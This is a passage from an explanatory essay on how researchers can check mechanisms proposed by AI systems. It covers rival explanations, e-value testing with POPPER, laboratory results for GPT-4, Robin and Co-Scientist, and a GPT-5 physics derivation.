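| Chance of Y after forcing X to 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of X after forcing M to 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance of Y after forcing M to 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Forcing X would distinguish mechanism A from B and C, but not B from C. Forcing M and measuring both X and Y would distinguish all three. A researcher who works out the predictions first can therefore choose a more informative experiment.

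Observational records can still rule out some mechanisms. If the protein and the disease were separate causes of inflammation, they would be unrelated in the whole population, and the chance of disease in someone with the protein would be 0.50 instead of 0.68. Averin and colleagues stress that such inferences assume, among other things, that nobody has overlooked a common cause.

### The argument for declaring assumptions

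McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that most scientific data leave this kind of choice open. Scientists seldom observe the causes that interest them. They observe related measurements, or proxies, such as a symptom or the amount of a protein. Many combinations of hidden causes and ways of measuring them can produce the same proxies. *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) gives a case in which the chain, the reverse chain and the common cause can all produce the same measurements even when the three variables are hidden.

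Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Suppose mechanisms A and B produce identical records, and a method chooses between them from those records alone. Because the records are the same, the method's probabilities of choosing A and of choosing B are the same whichever mechanism is true. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the method chooses at least one of the mechanisms no more than half the time. When that mechanism is the true one, the method is wrong at least half the time, however many records it has.

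McCormick uses miasma theory, the old idea that bad air causes epidemics, to illustrate the problem. Foul smells, stagnant water and poor drainage did predict disease, and reforms based on the theory often improved health. But germ theory could also explain this, because sewage both smells and carries microbes. To decide between the theories, scientists needed evidence that separated the effects of smell from those of microbes. They got it by comparing people who drank from different water sources, growing microbes in the laboratory and infecting animals with them.

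His example of success is Gregor Mendel's pea experiments. Mendel crossed plants that had round yellow seeds with plants that had wrinkled green ones, then crossed the offspring with one another. In the next generation, round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green seeds appeared in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel proposed that each parent passes on separate factors for shape and colour.

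McCormick compares this with a deliberately crude rival, in which two weighted coin flips determine each seed's shape and colour, whatever its parents. If round and yellow each come up three quarters of the time, 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of the seeds are round and yellow, and the other types make up 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16, which again gives a 9:3:3:1 ratio.

The explanations imply different results for a test cross, in which a hybrid plant is crossed with a wrinkled green one. Under Mendel's explanation, a quarter of the seeds will be of each of the four types, while under the coin-flip explanation, 9/16 will still be round and yellow. The results can distinguish the explanations only if someone has recorded which plants were the parents, so a table of pooled seed counts would not be enough, however large.

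In a simulation, McCormick trained 60 small neural networks to predict the test cross. On average, networks trained only on crosses between hybrids gave round yellow seeds a probability of nearly one half. With labelled data from more kinds of cross, networks of the same design gave each type of seed 24% to 26%. The added data included the test cross itself, which makes the improvement less impressive, but the result still shows that the networks needed a different kind of data rather than a better design.

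McCormick argues that language models make the problem worse because they tend to turn conflicting explanations into one fluent story. He calls this "narrative collapse". People do it too, but a language model can do it quickly and on a large scale. A list of contributing factors is no better unless it shows which explanations conflict and what evidence would distinguish them. McCormick does not measure how often models produce narrative collapse, and says the rate will vary with the model, the prompt and the task.

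He therefore proposes that every claimed mechanism come with a short "mechanism card" stating:

- what the authors assume about the mechanism, including what they have excluded;
- how they think the measurements relate to the hidden causes;
- what the data settle under those assumptions, and what remains open;
- at least one result that would rule the mechanism out.

If several mechanisms still fit the data, authors should report all of them, along with any conclusions they share. In the protein example, a card for mechanism A might state its assumption that the protein rises before inflammation begins. Readers could then ask whether anyone had checked the timing.

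### Objections

People often do useful science without settling the mechanism, as the sanitary reformers did. McCormick accepts this and applies his standard only to claims to have discovered a general mechanism. This limit is reasonable, but an author could avoid the standard by writing "suggests", even if readers then treat the mechanism as established.

Another objection is that the simplest explanation will usually be right. He replies that preferring simplicity is itself an assumption, so authors should declare it. For example, to someone who has seen only the pooled pea counts, two coin flips are arguably a simpler explanation than hidden factors inherited from each parent.

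Sometimes it also doesn't matter which rival is true. Under both B and C, lowering the protein would not prevent the disease, so a company deciding whether to develop a drug against the protein doesn't need to tell them apart. McCormick agrees that rivals are equivalent if they give the same answer to the question at hand, but he worries that a model's story usually contains many further claims that the evidence does not support.

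The most serious objection is that larger models and better data will pick out the true mechanism. He concedes that new kinds of data can do this, and his proof covers only methods that rely on the same evidence. A language model's training data also includes reports of many experiments outside the dataset. For instance, the model might use the finding that gene variants which lower CRP do not lower the risk of heart disease to reject an explanation that the dataset alone would allow. This helps much less with a new mechanism, because nobody has yet done the experiments that would rule out its rivals.

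### Recycled or newly made nucleotides

Kosmos's analysis of cooled mouse brains is a real case of underidentification. The data came from *Preoptic activation induces a torpor-like hypothermic and hypometabolic state that is cerebroprotective* (Kamal, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers activated neurons that regulate temperature in mice, which cooled them into a torpor-like state. After a stroke, the cooled mice had 25 cubic millimetres of dead brain tissue on average, compared with 57 in the control group. To investigate why, the researchers measured small molecules in the brains of 17 other mice, half an hour after activating the neurons. These mice included six controls, six that cooled and five that a warm room kept from cooling.

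Cells can make nucleotides by recycling ready-made parts (salvage) or by building them from simpler raw materials. Kosmos favoured salvage because the cooled mice had less of several ready-made parts and more of several finished nucleotides. It ruled out building from raw materials because nucleotide levels did not correlate strongly with raw material levels.

However, the amount of a substance does not show how fast cells are making it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cell contains 100 units of a nucleotide and uses up 10% of them each minute. It replaces the 10 lost units by recycling 8 and building 2. The amount would settle at about 140 units after any of these changes:

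- Recycling rises from 8 to 12 units a minute.
- New production rises from 2 to 6 units a minute.
- Use falls from 10% to about 7% a minute.

The fall in the parts also fits more than one mechanism. It fits recycling better than new production alone, because recycling uses the parts up. But cells release the same parts when they break nucleotides down, so if cooling slowed the breakdown, nucleotides would increase and the parts would become scarcer, as they did in Kosmos's analysis.

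The missing correlation is also weak evidence against new production. Cells may have plenty of raw material and control production through their enzymes, in which case the amounts of raw material and product need not rise together. The sample was small as well, and even if Kosmos used all 17 mice, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.48.

Mitchener and colleagues concede that, without data on rates, the conclusion about new production "cannot be considered definitive". They still present the run as a successful reproduction of the human finding, partly because Kosmos's estimates of the largest changes were almost identical to the original ones (R² = 0.998). That agreement shows that Kosmos did the calculations correctly, but it adds no support for recycling because both analyses used the same measurements.

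Kamal and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that recycling "could support" energy conservation, called their observations correlative and left measurements of the rates to future work. Their results also do not rule out chance as the explanation for the increases in individual nucleotides. They selected 15 substances with a lenient threshold, and only three remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Those three did not include inosine, cytidine or uridine monophosphate, the nucleotides whose increase Kosmos took as a sign of recycling.

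It is also unclear whether the nucleotides help protect the brain. Cooling might increase recycling, which then limits the damage, or it might change the nucleotides and protect the brain in some other way. The researchers measured nucleotides and stroke damage in different mice, so they could not check whether the mice with the largest nucleotide changes had the least damage.

### Asking for rivals and writing down their predictions

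A researcher who gets a mechanism from an AI can ask it for several others that fit the same data. Models can do this reasonably well when there are few possibilities. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles for which every valid answer was known. In one, a model saw which parts of a network responded when one part was disturbed, and had to propose causal diagrams that fit those responses. On networks with six parts, GPT-5 found 99% of the valid diagrams. When there were 160 valid diagrams, all its proposals were still valid, but it repeated itself and found only 71% of them.

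In a harder puzzle about gene interactions, allowing three times as many attempts did not reliably help. The models strongly favoured simple answers, so Chen and colleagues also asked for answers at set levels of complexity. This improved coverage for four of seven models but reduced it for the other three. A request for rival mechanisms should therefore specify how they must differ, for example in the direction of causation or in whether a third factor is responsible.

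Asking several models instead of one may add only a little variety to the hypotheses. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared ten hypotheses from one model with ten from ten different models. The effective number of distinct hypotheses rose only from 2.9 to 3.6 for materials science papers and from 2.6 to 3.1 for biology papers. These figures may understate the variety, because the software that produced them compares the meaning of texts and could score "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" as nearly the same idea.

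The list should always include "no effect". The user has to ask for it because models rarely generate it unprompted. For the cooled mice, "no effect" would mean that the nucleotide differences were due to chance.

The next step is to write down what each rival mechanism predicts. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that this matters. The study used simulated organisms with 20 invented genes and a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. Seven language models could run up to 31 experiments on each organism, then had to name the fault and propose a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 successfully treated all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but scored only 55% for naming the fault.

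The models seldom named the wrong fault for lack of evidence. When an experiment could rule out a rival fault, they ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions where they ran one. In one session, the agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Every result fitted the true fault better, but the agent still blamed G008, and its treatment worked despite the wrong diagnosis.

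Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models complete records of past experiments and two possible faults to choose from. The models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when the records included each fault's predicted result for every experiment, and 51% to 74% of the time when they did not. The models could compare a result with a prediction, but they often could not work out the prediction themselves.

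Those predictions came from the simulator, so they were correct. A model's own predictions may be wrong, so a researcher should check them or, where the mechanism can be written as equations, calculate them with code. It also helps to decide in advance which results would favor neither mechanism. When two faults predicted almost the same result, most models chose one instead of answering that the experiment could not distinguish them.

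For the cooled mice, the list might look like this. A label is a traceable atom that shows where a molecule's parts came from.

| Explanation | Prediction for the amounts | Prediction for the rates |
|---|---|---|
| More recycling | Nucleotides rise, parts fall | Labelled parts enter nucleotides faster |
| More new production | Nucleotides rise, parts need not fall | Labelled raw materials enter nucleotides faster |
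| Slower breakdown | Nucleotides rise, parts fall | Labelled nucleotides disappear more slowly |
| No effect | No consistent difference in new mice | No consistent difference in new mice |

Measuring the amounts again in new mice could test whether there is any effect, but it could not distinguish recycling from slower breakdown, which would take an experiment on the rates.

Models may need prompting to look for such experiments. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing examples. The models often proposed examples that fitted their current guess. For instance, if a model guesses "numbers rising by two" and the real rule is "any rising numbers", trying 8, 10, 12 won't reveal the mistake, but trying 1, 2, 3 will. Instructions designed to counter this habit raised the average success rate from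 42% to 56%.

Sometimes no available experiment can separate the rivals. This was true of 7 of the 60 organisms that Gogleva and colleagues studied, even though every experiment was free and exact predictions were available. When this happens, the researcher should report every mechanism that still fits, even if the AI named only one.

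## Testing a mechanism with new data and laboratory experiments

Even when an experiment can distinguish between rival mechanisms, someone still has to run it, and a positive result may support the proposed mechanism less than it seems to. For example, a drug can kill cancer cells even if the AI that proposed it was wrong about how it works.

### Predictions that can fail

To test a mechanism, a researcher works out what each essential step implies and looks for an implication that might turn out to be false. In Kosmos's account of ageing, for example, neurons lose their flippases, expose a fat on their surface, and are then removed by immune cells. "Old mice will have fewer neurons in this region" is a poor test, because neurons can die for many reasons and the prediction could easily come true without the mechanism. Predictions about the middle of the chain are more informative:

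- Old neurons expose more of the fat than young ones.
- Restoring flippase activity in old neurons reduces the exposed fat.
- If immune cells cannot recognise the fat, more of these neurons survive.

The first prediction is about whether the exposure happens at all. The other two are about whether one step causes the next, so testing them requires an intervention. Before starting, the researcher should write down how large a difference the mechanism implies and check that the experiment could detect it, because otherwise a negative result can always be blamed on a small sample.

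The data should also be new, because a mechanism devised to fit a dataset will usually fit it. More data of the same kind may not be enough. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speeches in the US Congress. Earlier AI systems had found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker, but the pattern reversed in other sessions because the phrase was linked to whichever party held the majority.

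### Adding up the evidence from several tests

Testing several predictions makes a false positive more likely. Suppose there is no effect, and a researcher runs five independent tests and reports success if any p-value is below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. An AI agent can run five tests in minutes, so it can easily make this mistake.

E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number that measures evidence against a null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the e-value must average no more than 1 over many repetitions. It works like a bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, someone who starts with $1 and keeps betting everything can't expect to make money. Their total can reach $20 at most one time in 20, because otherwise the average would be above $1, so a total of $20 is good evidence that the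 null hypothesis is false.

One formula for turning a p-value into an e-value is:

**e = 0.5 ÷ √p**

If the null hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5 ÷ √p over that range is exactly 1. The researcher multiplies the e-values as the results come in:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
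| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 2 | 25 |

For a 5% error rate, the threshold is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, so the researcher can reject the null hypothesis after the third test. That test would not have been significant alone, but it added enough to the earlier evidence. Any p-value above 0.25 lowers the product, and a p-value of 1 halves it. A single test would need a strict p-value of 0.000625 or less to reach 20, but the researcher can stop or continue after each test without raising the error rate.

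This guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

1. **The main null hypothesis implies the null hypothesis of every test.** If the proposed cause really has no effect, each test must really have nothing to find.
2. **Each p-value is valid given the earlier results.** The first result can influence the choice of the second test, but the researcher must not have seen the second test's data. If the second test reanalyses the same patients, its p-value of 0.04 may largely repeat the first result, and multiplying would count the same evidence twice.
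3. **The decision to stop depends only on the results so far.** The product must include every completed test, including the unwelcome ones.

### How POPPER automates the tests

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built POPPER, a system that uses language models to follow this procedure. A design agent proposes a test of the hypothesis. It is given the names and descriptions of the available data but not the values, which helps meet the second condition. A relevance checker, also a language model, rejects tests whose null hypothesis does not follow from the main null hypothesis. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis code and returns a p-value. POPPER continues until the product of the e-values passes the threshold or it has run a set number of tests.

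In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first test found no sign of physical interaction between the relevant proteins (p = 1.0), which gave an e-value of 0.5. The second found that ZAP70 activity correlated with the activity of interleukin-2 pathway genes across tissues (p = 0.0088), which raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third returned no p-value. The fourth found that rare variants of ZAP70 were associated with immune traits (p = 0.00047), and the product reached 30.78, well above the threshold of 10 for a 10% error rate. The three p-values alone would give a product about twice as large, so POPPER seems to have counted the failed test as another 0.5.

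The second of these tests probably does not meet the first condition. ZAP70 is active mainly in T cells, which also produce interleukin-2, so a tissue with many T cells will tend to show high activity for both, whether or not ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2. ZAP70 does help to switch on interleukin-2. POPPER's conclusion was therefore right, but it rested partly on a test that a false hypothesis could also have passed.

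To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of the datasets, which destroys any real relation, and counted how often POPPER still accepted a hypothesis. They used DiscoveryBench, which contains hypotheses from six fields, as well as two sets about genes that regulate immune signals. The table shows the results for DiscoveryBench and for interleukin-2, with a target error rate of 10%.

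| Method | False positives, DiscoveryBench | True hypotheses accepted, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | True hypotheses accepted, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 63.8% | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 61.0% | 34.0% | 89.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 31.1% | 74.1% | 26.4% | 80.0% |
| General coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8% | 38.3% | 0% | 1.0% |

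POPPER stayed close to its target, and results for the other immune signal were similar. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, accepted more true hypotheses but far too many false ones. It assumes that the tests are independent and does not allow for stopping early. The general agent made few false claims on interleukin-2 mainly because it accepted almost no hypotheses. These rates are approximate because each immune set had only 20 true hypotheses and 50 shuffled ones.

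Nine computational biologists also did the interleukin-2 task. Their error rates were similar to POPPER's, though the group was too small to show that the rates were equal, and POPPER was 9.7 times faster. POPPER's results depended heavily on the language model it used. It accepted 78% of the shuffled interleukin-2 hypotheses with Claude Haiku 3.5 and 3.1% with OpenAI's o1. Both models are now old, but a laboratory that uses such a system can run the same check with its current model.

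Huang and colleagues also examined 128 failed runs. The agent misinterpreted p-values in 35.9% of them and chose ineffective tests in 28.1%. In 17.2%, it ran tests that did not follow from the hypothesis. The researchers found only one hallucination, so checking for invented facts would have caught very few failures.

### What a low error rate leaves out

Shuffling removes the misleading relations that real data often contain. In shuffled data, CRP would have no association with heart disease, and POPPER would usually find nothing. In real data, CRP and heart disease are associated, so a series of tests for association could produce a very large e-value for "CRP causes heart disease", which is probably false. POPPER's error rate is how often it finds a relation where none exists. Testing a mechanism this way requires null hypotheses that each state that a causal step does not occur, and tests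 that can distinguish causation from association.

A 10% error rate also doesn't mean that 90% of accepted hypotheses are true. As with the relations in TruthHypo, that share depends on how many of the hypotheses were true to begin with. Huang and colleagues give the extreme case, in which all the hypotheses are false, so any that are accepted are false discoveries.

A laboratory testing many mechanisms therefore needs a higher threshold. With 20 mechanisms and a 5% error rate, it could require an e-value of at least 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 for each, which limits the chance of accepting even one false hypothesis to 5%. A less strict method limits the average share of false hypotheses among those accepted. The laboratory accepts the *k* mechanisms with the highest e-values if each e-value is at least 400 ÷ *k*, so four mechanisms with e-values above 100 would all pass. Huang and colleagues suggested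 both approaches but did not test them with POPPER.

Reworking a single idea until it succeeds causes the same problem. Sengupta and colleagues built ExperiGen, a system that can revise a hypothesis several times after seeing the results. It divides the significance threshold by the number of revisions allowed, so with five revisions a p-value has to be below 0.01 instead of 0.05. Data scientists who reviewed the output estimated that under 5% of the system's discoveries were false, compared with 20% to 25% for earlier methods. This rule corrects only for revisions of one idea, so a laboratory still has to correct for the number of separate ideas it tries.

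### GPT-4's drug pairs for breast cancer

Laboratory experiments can help show whether a treatment works, but they do not always test the explanation that came with it. *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (Abdel-Rehim, Zenil, King and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example because it includes GPT-4's explanations alongside the results. The team asked GPT-4 for pairs of affordable drugs that would harm MCF7, a breast cancer cell line, while sparing MCF10A, a non-cancerous breast cell line.

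GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs of drugs used for other conditions and gave a one-sentence mechanism for each pair. The researchers tested all 12, gave GPT-4 a summary of the results, and then tested the four new pairs it proposed. When asked a third time, GPT-4 suggested three pairs, including celecoxib with quinacrine, which it had proposed in the first round and which had done badly.

The experiments measured how well the cells survived at different doses. Each pair's synergy score is roughly how much more the pair inhibited the cells than the better of its two drugs did alone, in percentage points averaged over the doses. Five of the first 12 pairs had positive scores, and three of these scored higher than both established cancer treatments used for comparison. Three of the four later pairs also had positive scores.

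However, the comparison treatments were not very difficult to beat. One scored 1.02 and the other −2.59, so the second pair of cancer drugs did worse together than the better drug alone. GPT-4 had chosen these treatments, and Abdel-Rehim and colleagues acknowledge that it might have been wiser to choose them without its help. They retested three of the successful pairs, and all three scores stayed positive, but disulfiram with hydroxychloroquine no longer showed more synergy in cancer cells than in non-cancerous cells.

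The combination of itraconazole, an antifungal drug, and atenolol, a blood pressure drug, had the highest score in the first round, 4.83. In GPT-4's explanation, atenolol would reduce stress signals and so help itraconazole disrupt the cancer cells' membranes. Itraconazole damages fungal membranes by blocking the production of ergosterol, which mammalian cells do not make. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had applied the fungal mechanism to human cells. When they asked it directly whether mammalian cells make ergosterol, it correctly answered no.

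Some of the other mechanisms could not have operated in a dish of cells, which has no stomach or kidneys. GPT-4 proposed that cimetidine would help by reducing stomach acid and that furosemide would help by reducing sodium reabsorption in the kidneys. The furosemide pair still had a slightly positive score, but any real benefit would need another explanation.

Other explanations may be right, but cell survival data alone cannot confirm them. In GPT-4's explanation for disulfiram with simvastatin, simvastatin disrupts lipid rafts (cholesterol-rich patches in the cell membrane), which increases oxidative damage from disulfiram. This pair scored 3.29 at first and 4.75 when retested. A test of the mechanism would measure the rafts and the oxidative damage, then restore the cells' cholesterol. If the explanation is correct, restoring the cholesterol should remove the extra effect.

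Abdel-Rehim and colleagues conclude that language models can form useful new hypotheses, but acknowledge that some of GPT-4's explanations were biologically flawed. Their results support this conclusion for hypotheses that a particular pair of drugs will work, although the tests used cells in a laboratory, not patients. The results provide little support for GPT-4's explanations of why the drugs would work.

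### Robin's candidate for an eye disease

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied a more elaborate system, Robin, to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, combines agents that search the literature with an agent, Finch, that analyses experimental data. People carry out the laboratory work.

Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms of the disease and a way to test drugs against each one. Its top-ranked mechanism was a problem in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina. These cells engulf and digest the worn-out tips of light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis, but do so less well in people with the disease. Robin then read about 400 more papers and proposed 30 candidate drugs for increasing phagocytosis.

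The researchers tested the top five, one of which was a combination of two substances. Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased phagocytosis. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the second-round data found a 1.75-fold increase. The human analyst subtracted background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues report that this signal was minimal, so the subtraction probably does not explain the gap. Both analyses support an increase, but judging whether it is large enough to matter requires knowing which figure is right.

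The experiment also measured a substitute for the natural process. Robin had suggested feeding the cells the material they engulf in the eye, the outer segments of light-sensing cells. The researchers instead used particles derived from *E. coli*, because these were available, and measured how brightly the particles glowed after the cells had taken them into an acidic compartment. Cells might handle bacterial particles differently from the material they normally clear. A more natural test was possible in principle, since Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues had already screened for substances that increase the uptake of outer segments in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* (2020).

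Robin suggested measuring gene activity in treated cells to investigate how the drugs work. Y-27632, which blocks ROCK, roughly tripled the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, with an adjusted p-value of about 10⁻⁸³. A p-value that small makes chance an implausible explanation for the difference, but it doesn't show that ABCA1 helps the cells engulf more. The cells might make more of the pump because they have engulfed more, or blocking ROCK might increase ABCA1 activity and engulfment separately. Ghareeb and colleagues note that further work is needed to find out whether any treatment that increases phagocytosis would cause the same changes in gene activity.

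Disabling ABCA1 and then giving the drug would be a good test. If phagocytosis still rose by the same amount, ABCA1 could not be essential to the increase. The test would also need to include ripasudil, because the abstract presents the gene results as an investigation of how ripasudil works, but the cells in the gene experiment had received Y-27632.

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2026) made a more careful claim in *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery*, the version published in Nature. The preprint's abstract refers to "a novel treatment", while the Nature abstract refers to "promising therapeutic candidates" with efficacy in vitro (in cells outside the body). It also reports that a second drug, KL001, was effective in vitro. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) add in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the published work includes validation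 in primary human cells, which come directly from tissue and usually resemble the body's own cells more closely than long-established cell lines do.

The largest remaining step is to show that better phagocytosis leads to better vision. Ripasudil could increase phagocytosis without slowing the disease, just as ziltivekimab lowered CRP without preventing heart attacks. According to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026), the researchers say such treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

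Critics questioned how original the idea was. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* quotes Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, on people who called it "obvious in retrospect". White took this as a sign that they found the idea believable, and said what mattered was whether it would help patients. The developers also conceded that Robin had not made a leap bold enough to count as a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo.

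Robin's literature search partly supports the critics, because it had found a paper showing that Y-27632 could improve phagocytosis in cells from human donors. Robin's first success therefore partly repeated a known result. Ghareeb and colleagues maintain that nobody had proposed treating the dry form of the disease with ROCK inhibitors on this basis. An idea that follows closely from earlier work can still be useful, and the earlier work makes it more likely to be true.

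### Co-Scientist's drugs and a bacterial mechanism

Google's Co-Scientist has proposed drugs and an explanation for a biological puzzle. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes its application to acute myeloid leukaemia, drug targets and antimicrobial resistance. For leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, Co-Scientist helped to identify existing drugs and drug combinations that were active against cancer cells in vitro. The abstract reports these successes but not the number of proposals or failed tests, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from it.

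As with GPT-4's drug pairs, an effect on cancer cells does not show which molecular step caused it or establish that the drugs benefit patients. The researchers told Nature Asia that the drugs would need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. Co-Scientist also proposed drug targets for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. A claim about a target is closer to a claim about a mechanism, because it implies that changing the target will change the disease. But a drug that reduces scarring might do so by acting on something other than its intended target. Testing a second, unrelated drug against the same target, or disabling the target's gene, would help rule this out.

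The work on antimicrobial resistance tested a mechanism more directly. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already found through experiments an answer to how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread among different species of bacteria, but had not yet published it. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs: the DNA travels in particles that can use tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter.

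The laboratory evidence in this case was about the causal step itself, but the experiments were done before the AI proposed the mechanism. The group had also published part of the answer in 2023, when it reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The case is therefore good evidence that Co-Scientist can find a correct mechanism when much of the background is available, but weaker evidence about how often its proposals would hold up in experiments that nobody has done yet.

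Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) observed that Co-Scientist and Robin had mostly produced straightforward hypotheses of the form "this drug will work for that". These are easier to test than a long causal chain, which may be one reason the early successes include so many of them.

### Choosing which hypotheses to test

AI systems generate far more hypotheses than laboratories can test. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate at almost no cost, so a system can generate many candidates and learn from its failures. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and it may answer only part of the question. The review therefore leaves the choice of experiments to scientists.

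For a single mechanism, it usually makes sense to begin with a cheap test that has a good chance of ruling it out. Suppose a mechanism depends on two steps, and each independently has a 50% chance of failing. Testing one step in cells costs $2,000, and testing the other in mice costs $100,000. If the laboratory starts with the cells and stops after a failure, the expected cost is:

**$2,000 + 0.5 × $100,000 = $52,000**

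Starting with the mice would cost $100,000 + 0.5 × $2,000 = $101,000 on average. With more steps, the laboratory can divide the cost of each test by its chance of ruling the mechanism out and run the test with the lowest ratio first. The chances will be rough guesses, but the laboratory can still use them to identify a cheap experiment that should come before an expensive one.

When there are many mechanisms to test, an experiment is more valuable if it can settle several at once. For example, if six proposed explanations all require ageing neurons to expose the same fat, one good measurement could eliminate all six. An experiment can be postponed if its result would not change the next decision, even if the hypothesis is interesting.

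Robin used a model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for the first round of selection, comparing the drug candidates two at a time. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice what random selection would give. When given the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. As in HypoArena, agreement with experts doesn't show that a judge picks true hypotheses, and model judges can accept many false ones.

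The researchers tested only the top five candidates in the first round, so their results cannot show whether the ranking helped. A laboratory could find out by reserving a few tests for candidates chosen at random from the rest of the list. If the top-ranked candidates succeeded no more often than the random ones over many rounds, the laboratory could stop relying on the ranking. The random tests would also occasionally find a good candidate that the judge had ranked too low.

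How a system learns from its results depends on its goal. King contrasts Adam, which chose experiments to distinguish between hypotheses about yeast genes, with its successor Eve, which screened compounds for possible drugs and used each set of results to choose what to test next. Eve's approach suits a search for a strong effect. But a system can get better at finding effective drugs without learning why they work, so researchers who also want to know the mechanism have to set aside some experiments for that purpose.

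ExperiGen illustrates the same difference outside biology. It favours hypotheses that seem plausible and differ from those already confirmed, to avoid wasting expensive tests on near-duplicates. In a randomised test with a consumer brand, Sengupta and colleagues tried its hypotheses about what makes people fill in a sign-up form and observed an effect of +344% (p < 10⁻⁶). Randomisation makes it likely that the change to the form caused the increase. To find out why people responded, the team would need to test further versions of the form, changing one proposed cause at a time.

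Zitnik and colleagues want AI to keep a record that links each experimental result to the hypothesis behind it. Such a record would be most useful if it also included untested proposals and the predictions made before each experiment. Researchers could then calculate how often a system's hypotheses succeed, and count confirmed effects separately from confirmed mechanisms.

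## Checking a theoretical argument, with a published GPT-5 example

Some proposed explanations concern things nobody can yet measure, so a researcher has to judge them by reasoning alone. A derivation can be correct at every line and still not address the question it was meant to settle, so checking each line is not enough. *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), by the physicist Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University, develops an idea that came from OpenAI's GPT-5. It was published in the peer-reviewed journal Physics Letters B, but other physicists soon found that its central test did not measure what it was supposed to measure.

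### Could quantum mechanics be slightly nonlinear?

In quantum mechanics, a system's state contains everything anyone can know about it, and a quantity called the Hamiltonian determines how the state changes over time. In the standard theory, the Hamiltonian does not depend on the state, which makes the theory linear. This means that if state A turns into A′ and state B turns into B′, a combination of A and B turns into the same combination of A′ and B′.

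Linearity might be only an approximation. In 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed a theory in which the Hamiltonian depends slightly on the state, for example through the average result a measurement would give. Physicists still study such theories, partly because gravity might not be quantum. In *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, Fedida and Kent (2026) develop one in which matter produces gravity according to its average distribution. The state of the matter then affects the gravity that acts on it, which makes the theory nonlinear.

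Any such theory must also meet two requirements of relativity. The first is that no signal may travel faster than light. The second, called foliation independence, is that predictions must not depend on how we slice spacetime into moments. Many ways of slicing it are equally good, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. A theory can meet the second requirement and still allow faster-than-light signals once someone makes a measurement.

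### The criterion that GPT-5 proposed

Hsu tested AI models on his 2014 paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he writes that GPT-5 summarised the paper perfectly and then proposed a new approach to the problem using the Tomonaga–Schwinger formulation, which describes quantum fields on any slice through spacetime.

The derivation starts with two points, x and y, so far apart that light cannot travel from one to the other in time. Suppose one moves the slice slightly forward in time at x and then at y. Moving it at y first must give the same state. In the standard theory, where H(x) is the part of the Hamiltonian that belongs to point x, this requires:

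**[H(x), H(y)] = H(x)H(y) − H(y)H(x) = 0**

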